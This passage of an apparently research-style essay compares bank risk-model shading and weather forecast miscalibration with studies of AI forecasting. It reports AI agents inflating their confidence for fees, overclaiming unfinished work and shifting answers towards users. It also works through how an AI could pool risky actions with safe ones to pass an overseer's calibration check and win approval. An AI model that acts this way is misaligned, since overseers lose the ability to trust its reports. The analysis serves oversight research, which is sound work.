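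O'Brien and Szerszen also point out that the trading results typically included fees and commissions, which are usually positive, while the forecasts covered only changes in the value of the bank's positions. The fees made losses smaller and exceptions rarer, so the forecasts looked more cautious than they were. Rules that took effect in 2013 required banks to exclude this income from the comparison.

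### Shading through the choice of model

A bank can lower its value at risk without falsifying any number, by choosing a method that tends to give low results. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected information on the methods of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. They studied three choices that regulators leave to the bank:

- Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random scenarios, gave a value at risk about 10% higher than other methods such as historical simulation.
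- Scaling up a one-day forecast gave a result about 13% higher than forecasting ten days directly.
- Using more than the required one year of past data went with a value at risk about 50% higher.

The last figure is the least reliable because almost no bank changed the length of its data during the study, so the estimate compares different banks, which may also differ in other ways. The banks that used more data also had more exceptions, although this difference mostly came from the crisis.

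Outside crises, the less cautious methods rarely led to penalties. The banks averaged 0.35 exceptions a quarter, and a bank enters the yellow zone only when it averages 1.25. A bank can therefore have several times as many exceptions as its peers and remain in the green zone. Banks with low equity capital were about 30% less likely to choose the cautious option. In the version accepted for publication, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) add that banks with a less cautious simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk.

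These findings support the idea that incentives affect forecasts, and they don't depend on exceptions during the crisis. They also suggest that oversight of the method can help. Of 252 model changes supervisors approved, about 60% lowered capital requirements. Low-capital banks were no more likely than others to get a less cautious model approved, but they switched to more cautious models less often. The data don't include rejected requests, so supervisors may have blocked the worst ones, or banks may not have made them. Where there were more supervisors per bank, low-capital and high-capital banks used more similar methods.

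Regulators have since reduced their reliance on banks' own models. An international "output floor" prevents a bank's credit and market risk models from lowering its risk weights, which determine its capital requirements, below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. The 1996 framework is no longer in force, but supervisors still count exceptions to value at risk when they validate models. In March 2026, American regulators proposed to make a standard formula the default for market risk. Banks could use their own models only if supervisors approved them and they proved sound for each trading desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The rule was not final at the end of July, when the derivatives industry recommended changes in ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact* (2026).

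### The Weather Channel's 20%

Weather forecasters can be badly miscalibrated even without a comparable stake in the decision. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts published on The Weather Channel's website between November 2004 and January 2006 with the weather at 42 places in the United States.

The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%. But when it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. This was its most common same-day forecast, with 4,930 cases. If these forecasts had been calibrated, it would have rained in about 986 of those cases instead of about 271.

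An ordinary reliability diagram shows this error because it affects one stated value and no opposite error at that value cancels it. With forty such forecasts, a check would have an 82% chance of detecting the error and a 3% chance of wrongly flagging an accurate forecaster. Anyone who knows the record can also correct the error easily by reading a same-day 20% as about 5%.

Bickel and Kim trace the likely cause to the software. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the percentages. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the numbers that would fit the new description. It counted any chance of rain below about 29% as dry, and it appears to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. If The Weather Channel had given the correct average chance of rain for all its dry forecasts,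 they would have passed the calibration check despite this pooling. An AI under an approval threshold could similarly fail to distinguish between risks below the threshold, because those differences don't affect approval.

The error also varied by season. Same-day forecasts were too high by 3 percentage points on average from October to March and by almost 9 points from April to September. Checking each season separately, which needs only the date, would have shown the difference.

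Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise with almost 13 million forecasts from The Weather Channel, CustomWeather and the National Weather Service. By then The Weather Channel's average was nearly right. In the warm season, its next-day forecasts gave an average chance of rain of 22.5%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. But it rained 84% of the time when the stated chance was 70%, more often than when the stated chance was 80%.

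The National Weather Service's average forecast was further from how often it rained, at 18.9% compared with 22.0%. But its forecasts improved on the Brier score of a constant average forecast by 36%, compared with 33% for The Weather Channel. Forecasting fewer hours ahead gave the Weather Service an advantage in the west of the country, but it also scored better in the Northeast, where the timing was the same. Comparing only the average forecast with how often it rained would therefore have favored The Weather Channel, the less informative provider.

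At least one of The Weather Channel's errors was deliberate. It avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed that people would take them as an admission of ignorance. But a 50% forecast is quite informative, since it is more than twice the average frequency of rain. Concern about the audience's reaction made the forecasts less accurate, even though the company had no particular interest in whether people took umbrellas.

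### What carries over to AI forecasters

An AI's errors in quiet periods could cancel out its errors in critical ones, as the banks' did. An overseer should also check short stretches of the record and compare the errors in each stretch with the AI's gain. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, because a shock that surprises everyone should raise every bank's count. An overseer could compare several AIs in the same way, but copies of one model may share its blind spots and incentives.

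The delay between understating risk and being penalised for it also matters for AI. A bank that badly needs capital today may accept a higher requirement next year. An AI that learned to maximise approval of its current proposal might give later penalties no weight, and a newer version may have replaced it by the time the harms have accumulated.

Overseers of AI can run cleaner experiments than researchers could run on banks. Nobody could assign capital shortages to banks at random, so researchers had to rely on fixed effects and a regulatory border. An overseer can randomise an AI's reward for approval, or give the same version of the AI the same proposal with different stakes. But banks publish their equity capital, which gave researchers a measure of the incentive. An overseer may have no measure of what an AI gains from approval, and so nothing to compare the AI's errors with.

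Banks also provide much better data than AI systems do. Each bank produces a forecast and an outcome every trading day, and it expects an exception on 1% of days. If an AI states a 0.1% risk of serious harm, the overseer needs 2,500 completed actions to expect 2.5 harms, which is the number of exceptions a bank expects in one year. Trading losses appear in the accounts the next day, but harm from a software change may take months to appear.

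An AI trained to improve its Brier score would probably learn to correct an error like The Weather Channel's 20%, because correcting it improves the score without changing which cases share a forecast. A reliability diagram is still worth drawing, since it takes little work and reveals careless errors.

The output floor suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting shading. An overseer could work out how often each kind of action has caused serious harm, and limit how far below that rate the AI's forecast can lower the assumed risk. With the banks' figure of 72.5%, an action of a kind that causes serious harm 8% of the time would be assigned a risk of at least 5.8% whatever the AI stated, so a 5% threshold would block it. The floor would also block actions of that kind that the AI correctly rated as safe, unless someone other than the AI could confirm the lower risk.

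## Evidence from language models

Language models have a much shorter forecasting record than banks or weather services, and most of it concerns events they don't influence. The best AI systems now forecast those events about as accurately as the best people do, but their forecasts of their own work are much worse.

### Forecasts of world events

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically clear difference between superforecasters and the top systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. In September, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times'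 *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

One weakness of the ForecastBench comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so a statistical adjustment has to account for the different questions that they and the AIs answered. One superforecaster also objects, in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the benchmark tests several systems every two weeks, so one would eventually match the superforecasters' score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out. The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem of the old baseline because people and AIs answered the same questions.

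These rankings measure accuracy, which depends on both calibration and resolution. The evidence on calibration alone is less favorable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model to search for evidence before forecasting. The model's expected calibration error on 265 test questions was 0.128, the lowest in a group that included Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models. Small samples inflate this figure, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically score about 0.06 on 265 questions sorted evenly into ten bins.

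Good overall accuracy can also hide poor forecasts on one subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Because advances in AI tend to happen together, these misses may be one large error rather than many independent ones. Either way, a calibration check that pools all subjects would barely show them.

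An overseer needs forecasts of what will happen if somebody takes a particular action, and AIs that do well on ordinary questions may do worse on these. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute still thought that AIs were worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether AIs beat the average smart person.

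### Forecasts of their own success

Researchers have mostly tested a simpler forecast about an AI's own actions, whether it will complete a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix typically changes several files. A second agent, running on the same model, read each fix and stated the probability that it was correct.

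*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on terminal tasks, such as configuring a system by typing commands. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, before starting the task. Two of the models were small enough to run on a consumer device.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it believed it had at least an even chance of settling. The researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, leaving 87. The model settled nine of them, with computer-checked proofs.

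Every model was overconfident:

| Task | Model | Actual success rate | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes | GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 38 |
| Software fixes | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 |
| Software fixes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 |
| Terminal tasks, easier set | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 |
| Terminal tasks, easier set | Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 |
| Terminal tasks, easier set | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 |
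| Terminal tasks, harder set | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 15 |
| Terminal tasks, harder set | Tmax-9B | 32% | 24 |
| Terminal tasks, harder set | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 41 |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 10% | 51 |

On one terminal task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

The optimizer's curse probably explains part of ChatGPT's error, since ChatGPT picked the conjectures itself. Selection can't explain the other results, because those tasks came from fixed benchmarks.

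GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% chance of success on average but succeeded 35% of the time. An aggregate check would easily catch an AI this overconfident about its own work. With just 13 forecasts of 73% and a real success rate of 35%, counting the successes would expose the error 87% of the time. The same test would wrongly fail an accurate forecaster less than 4% of the time.

It is also easy to adjust forecasts afterwards so that they pass the check. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated to actual probabilities, to GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC was still only 0.58, and chance alone could explain the difference from 0.5, the score for guessing. The adjusted forecasts must mostly lie close to 35%, whether or not the code fix works. This record resembles a pooling AI's, but the likely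 cause here is that the model can't tell which fixes will work.

ChatGPT's forecasts, by contrast, were badly calibrated but informative. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time or the 0.093 from always stating 10%. But they ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. ChatGPT settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. Despite their poor calibration, these forecasts would be more useful for deciding which problems to try first than the corrected forecasts for the software fixes.

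Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving a probability made its forecasts less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the stated probability that a fix worked fell by about as much for working fixes as for broken ones, so a statistical correction would have been just as informative to the overseer. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell by 16 points for broken fixes and 8 for working ones, which suggests that the search helped the agent distinguish between them, though the difference could be due to chance.

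The same experiment gives reason for caution about using a second AI as a benchmark forecaster, because models can agree and still be wrong. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether a fix would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers asked them for bugs, the models agreed in 44% of cases, but 38% of the shared predictions were right.

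Training can make an agent's forecasts of its own success much better calibrated. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks. At every step, the agent stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed, and its reward included a Brier score for that forecast. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the forecasts also separated successes from failures better.

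Hathidara then asked where this improvement came from. A forecast can rank steps well because some tasks are easier, because an attempt is nearly over, or because the agent can tell that this attempt is going well. In recorded runs from three environments, the trained agents' forecasts had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The agents had learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks they would fail. They were worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is closer to what an overseer needs when choosing between two plans for the same update.

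### When a higher number pays

The models in these experiments had no stated reward for sounding confident, so their errors look careless. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave models an incentive to mislead. It turned a classic economic model into a benchmark and tested eight language models on it, with 39,569 calls in total.

In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 game, a sender sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a receiver a message, which need not be true. The receiver then chooses an action *a*. The receiver's payoff is −(*a* − ω)², so the receiver wants the action to match the number. The sender's payoff is −(*a* − ω − *b*)², so the sender wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed bias *b*.

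If both sides reason fully about each other, the sender reveals only which of a few intervals contains the number. A larger bias means fewer intervals. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative outcome has two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1.

The models simply stated the number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Whether the instructions stressed honesty or the sender's own payoff made almost no difference. A receiver who has seen enough past messages and numbers can subtract the bias and recover the true number, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating.

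A forecaster that consistently understates the risk of harm would fail a calibration check. Suppose it subtracts 4 percentage points from every risk, so that it states 5% for actions with a 9% risk and 10% for actions with a 14% risk. The rate of harm then exceeds the forecast by 4 points at every stated value, with no opposite errors to cancel the gap.

The coarse messages would pass a calibration check. Someone who hears only that the number lies between 0 and 0.26 should act on 0.13, the average of all the numbers that lead to that message. Stating 0.13 in all those cases would be calibrated, just as the AI is calibrated when it states 4% for safe and dangerous actions alike. The receiver has no average bias to subtract and can't tell a 0.02 from a 0.24.

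Some models could produce these coarse messages when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Two other reasoning models did so less often, and the four older models almost never did. When the researchers gave the wrong number of intervals as a control, only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes still gave the correct intervals, so the others may have been applying a familiar formula to whatever number they received.

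No model adopted the coarse strategy unprompted, but it would not have benefited the sender in this benchmark, where the receiver learns from the record what each message means. With a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.014 when it states the number plus the bias and 0.050 when it uses the two coarse messages. An approval threshold makes the coarse strategy better for the sender, because an AI can get dangerous actions approved by pooling them with safe ones. Hasani Balyani and colleagues write that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness benefits them, and name that as their next experiment.

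*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a setting closer to the approval problem. A user decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it to an AI, which earns a fee for every delegated task, successful or not. If the AI fails, it can lose the user's trust and therefore later fees. The researchers told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it report either high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of those it would probably complete. It made more false claims when the present fee counted for more than future ones.

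In a second version, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. Outside the game, it was right 72.6% of the time and stated an average confidence of 82.2%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. When it stated 90% or more, it was right 86.8% of the time without the fee and 74.0% with it.

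A calibration check would detect this inflation, but correcting the numbers would not undo all the harm, because the forecasts also lost resolution. The gap between the model's average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones shrank from 28.5 points to 13.9. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the first version of the game, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest AI. Even a user who knew exactly how the model misreported could recover only about 29% of that loss.

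Some inducements don't work. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents making audit estimates while someone pushed them towards a particular figure. Adding a hint of a promotion or a job made the agents yield less in all twelve settings, and in most settings they reported the matter to someone else more often. The hints also praised the agent, which may have affected the result. The setting matters too, because auditing standards prescribe how to respond to a job offer from a client, whereas the model's role in the delegation game was to earn fees. Models may also respond less when nobody spells out the payoffs, as in the audit-rule experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

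A model may also shift its forecast towards the user's opinion. *CheatBench* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave with and without a remark revealing that opinion. One question asked for the chance that a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease will be approved by 2040. Claude Fable, Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1–7% of the available distance towards a believer and 22–34% towards a sceptic. DeepSeek moved about half the distance in either direction. If believers and sceptics asked equally often, DeepSeek's shifts would largely cancel out in the average forecast, although both groups would get the wrong probability.

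A model may also produce a misleading report without stating a plan to mislead in its reasoning. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied games in which models announced an action and then chose what to do. In 4,724 of the 8,815 cases where they chose a different action from the one they had announced, their reasoning never mentioned the announcement. A reviewer who searched an AI's reasoning for a decision to understate risk might likewise find nothing.

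All these checks need true outcomes, and agents sometimes misreport those as well. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left work unfinished and described it misleadingly. In one experiment, the researchers required agents to share the work among helper agents. This helped, but agents still overclaimed in 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete. An overseer who relies on the AI to report whether an action caused harm may therefore be checking a misleading forecast against a misleading report of the outcome.

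### What training on proper scores produces

Developers can use any proper scoring rule to reward a model for good forecasts, but the choice of rule may affect what the model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different rules on 7,076 questions about news events, then tested it on 965 others:

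| Scoring rule used as reward | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses those near 50% | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

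The logarithmic model is nearly indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, which would typically have a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.03 on 965 questions by chance.

The logarithmic and Brier models have almost the same Brier score. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each had improved. It splits a forecaster's errors into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), lack of information about the outcome, and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). The Brier model had gained the most information and reduced noise very little. More of the logarithmic model's improvement came from lower noise.

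The distinction matters to an overseer because averaging several forecasts of the same action reduces noise but can't add missing information. An overseer who picked the model with the lowest calibration error would pick the logarithmic model, even though the Brier model had more information. By this estimate, the Beta(8,8) model also had more information than the logarithmic model, despite being the worst calibrated of the five, but the results for both Beta rules depended on how the researchers sampled the forecasts.

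The main comparison used only one training run per rule. When the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance changed, but the contrast between information and noise remained. The lead authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose software built the question set. Hathidara found less evidence that the rule matters. Six calibration rewards, not all of them proper, produced agents with statistically indistinguishable AUROCs.

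Even a scoring rule that stresses low probabilities would do little to deter a forecaster from understating a probability to get below an overseer's 5% approval threshold. At 5%, Beta(2,8) penalises a small misstatement about 2.5 times as heavily as the Brier score does when both are on the same scale. But stating 4.9% instead of 5.5% would still worsen the expected score by only about 0.00009, so a slight reward for approval would outweigh the penalty.

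The rewards in these training experiments didn't depend on what anyone decided after reading the forecast, so the experiments can't show whether training for approval produces targeted shading. Training can confine miscalibration to selected cases, since in 2024 researchers deliberately trained a language model to be miscalibrated only on marked inputs. It is unclear whether ordinary training would ever do this by accident.

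### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested for targeted shading in an AI's forecasts about actions it proposes. Arghal and colleagues tested an AI's forecasts of its own success and found distortion broad enough for an ordinary check to detect.

A direct test needs a setting where researchers can find out the real risk of every proposal, including the refused ones. Several projects could provide one. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) uses artificial worlds with known rules of cause and effect, so researchers can find the consequence of each possible action. *Software World Models* (2026) trains a language model on the results of running code changes to predict what a new change will break. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload repeatedly from the same saved position. If they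 replayed a proposal with a 5% risk 1,000 times, their estimate of that risk would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

The AI would propose actions and forecast each one's risk of harm, and a simulated overseer would approve actions whose forecast risk is below a threshold. The researchers would randomize whether the AI gains from approval and whether the threshold is 5% or 10%. They would measure how far each forecast falls below the real risk, and how that gap changes with the reward and the threshold.

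A merely overconfident AI would understate risks by similar amounts whatever the approval threshold. An AI that shades its forecasts to get actions approved would state just under 5% for an action with a 7% risk when the threshold is 5%, but would state 7% when the threshold is 10%. The number of actions approved only because of such misstatements would measure the practical damage.

Forecasts for safe actions would be equally informative. An AI gains nothing directly by stating 4.9% for an action with a 2% risk. If it overstated such risks only when it benefited from approval, that would suggest it was using safe actions to offset understated risks elsewhere in its record. The researchers could also train some copies of the AI to win approval while passing a calibration check, and see whether they give safe and risky actions the same forecast (pooling), as the theory of persuasion predicts.

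The wording around the numbers also needs checking, because a correct probability with a reassuring description would pass every calibration check. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) includes a scoring guide that flags a model for planning to describe the same 15% risk differently to each manager whose approval it needs.

Before interpreting a negative result, the researchers would have to show that the AI could tell safe actions from dangerous ones when it had nothing to gain, and that it did not treat the exercise as a test. GPT-5.2-Codex could barely distinguish its working fixes from its broken ones, so it would have had little information to withhold.
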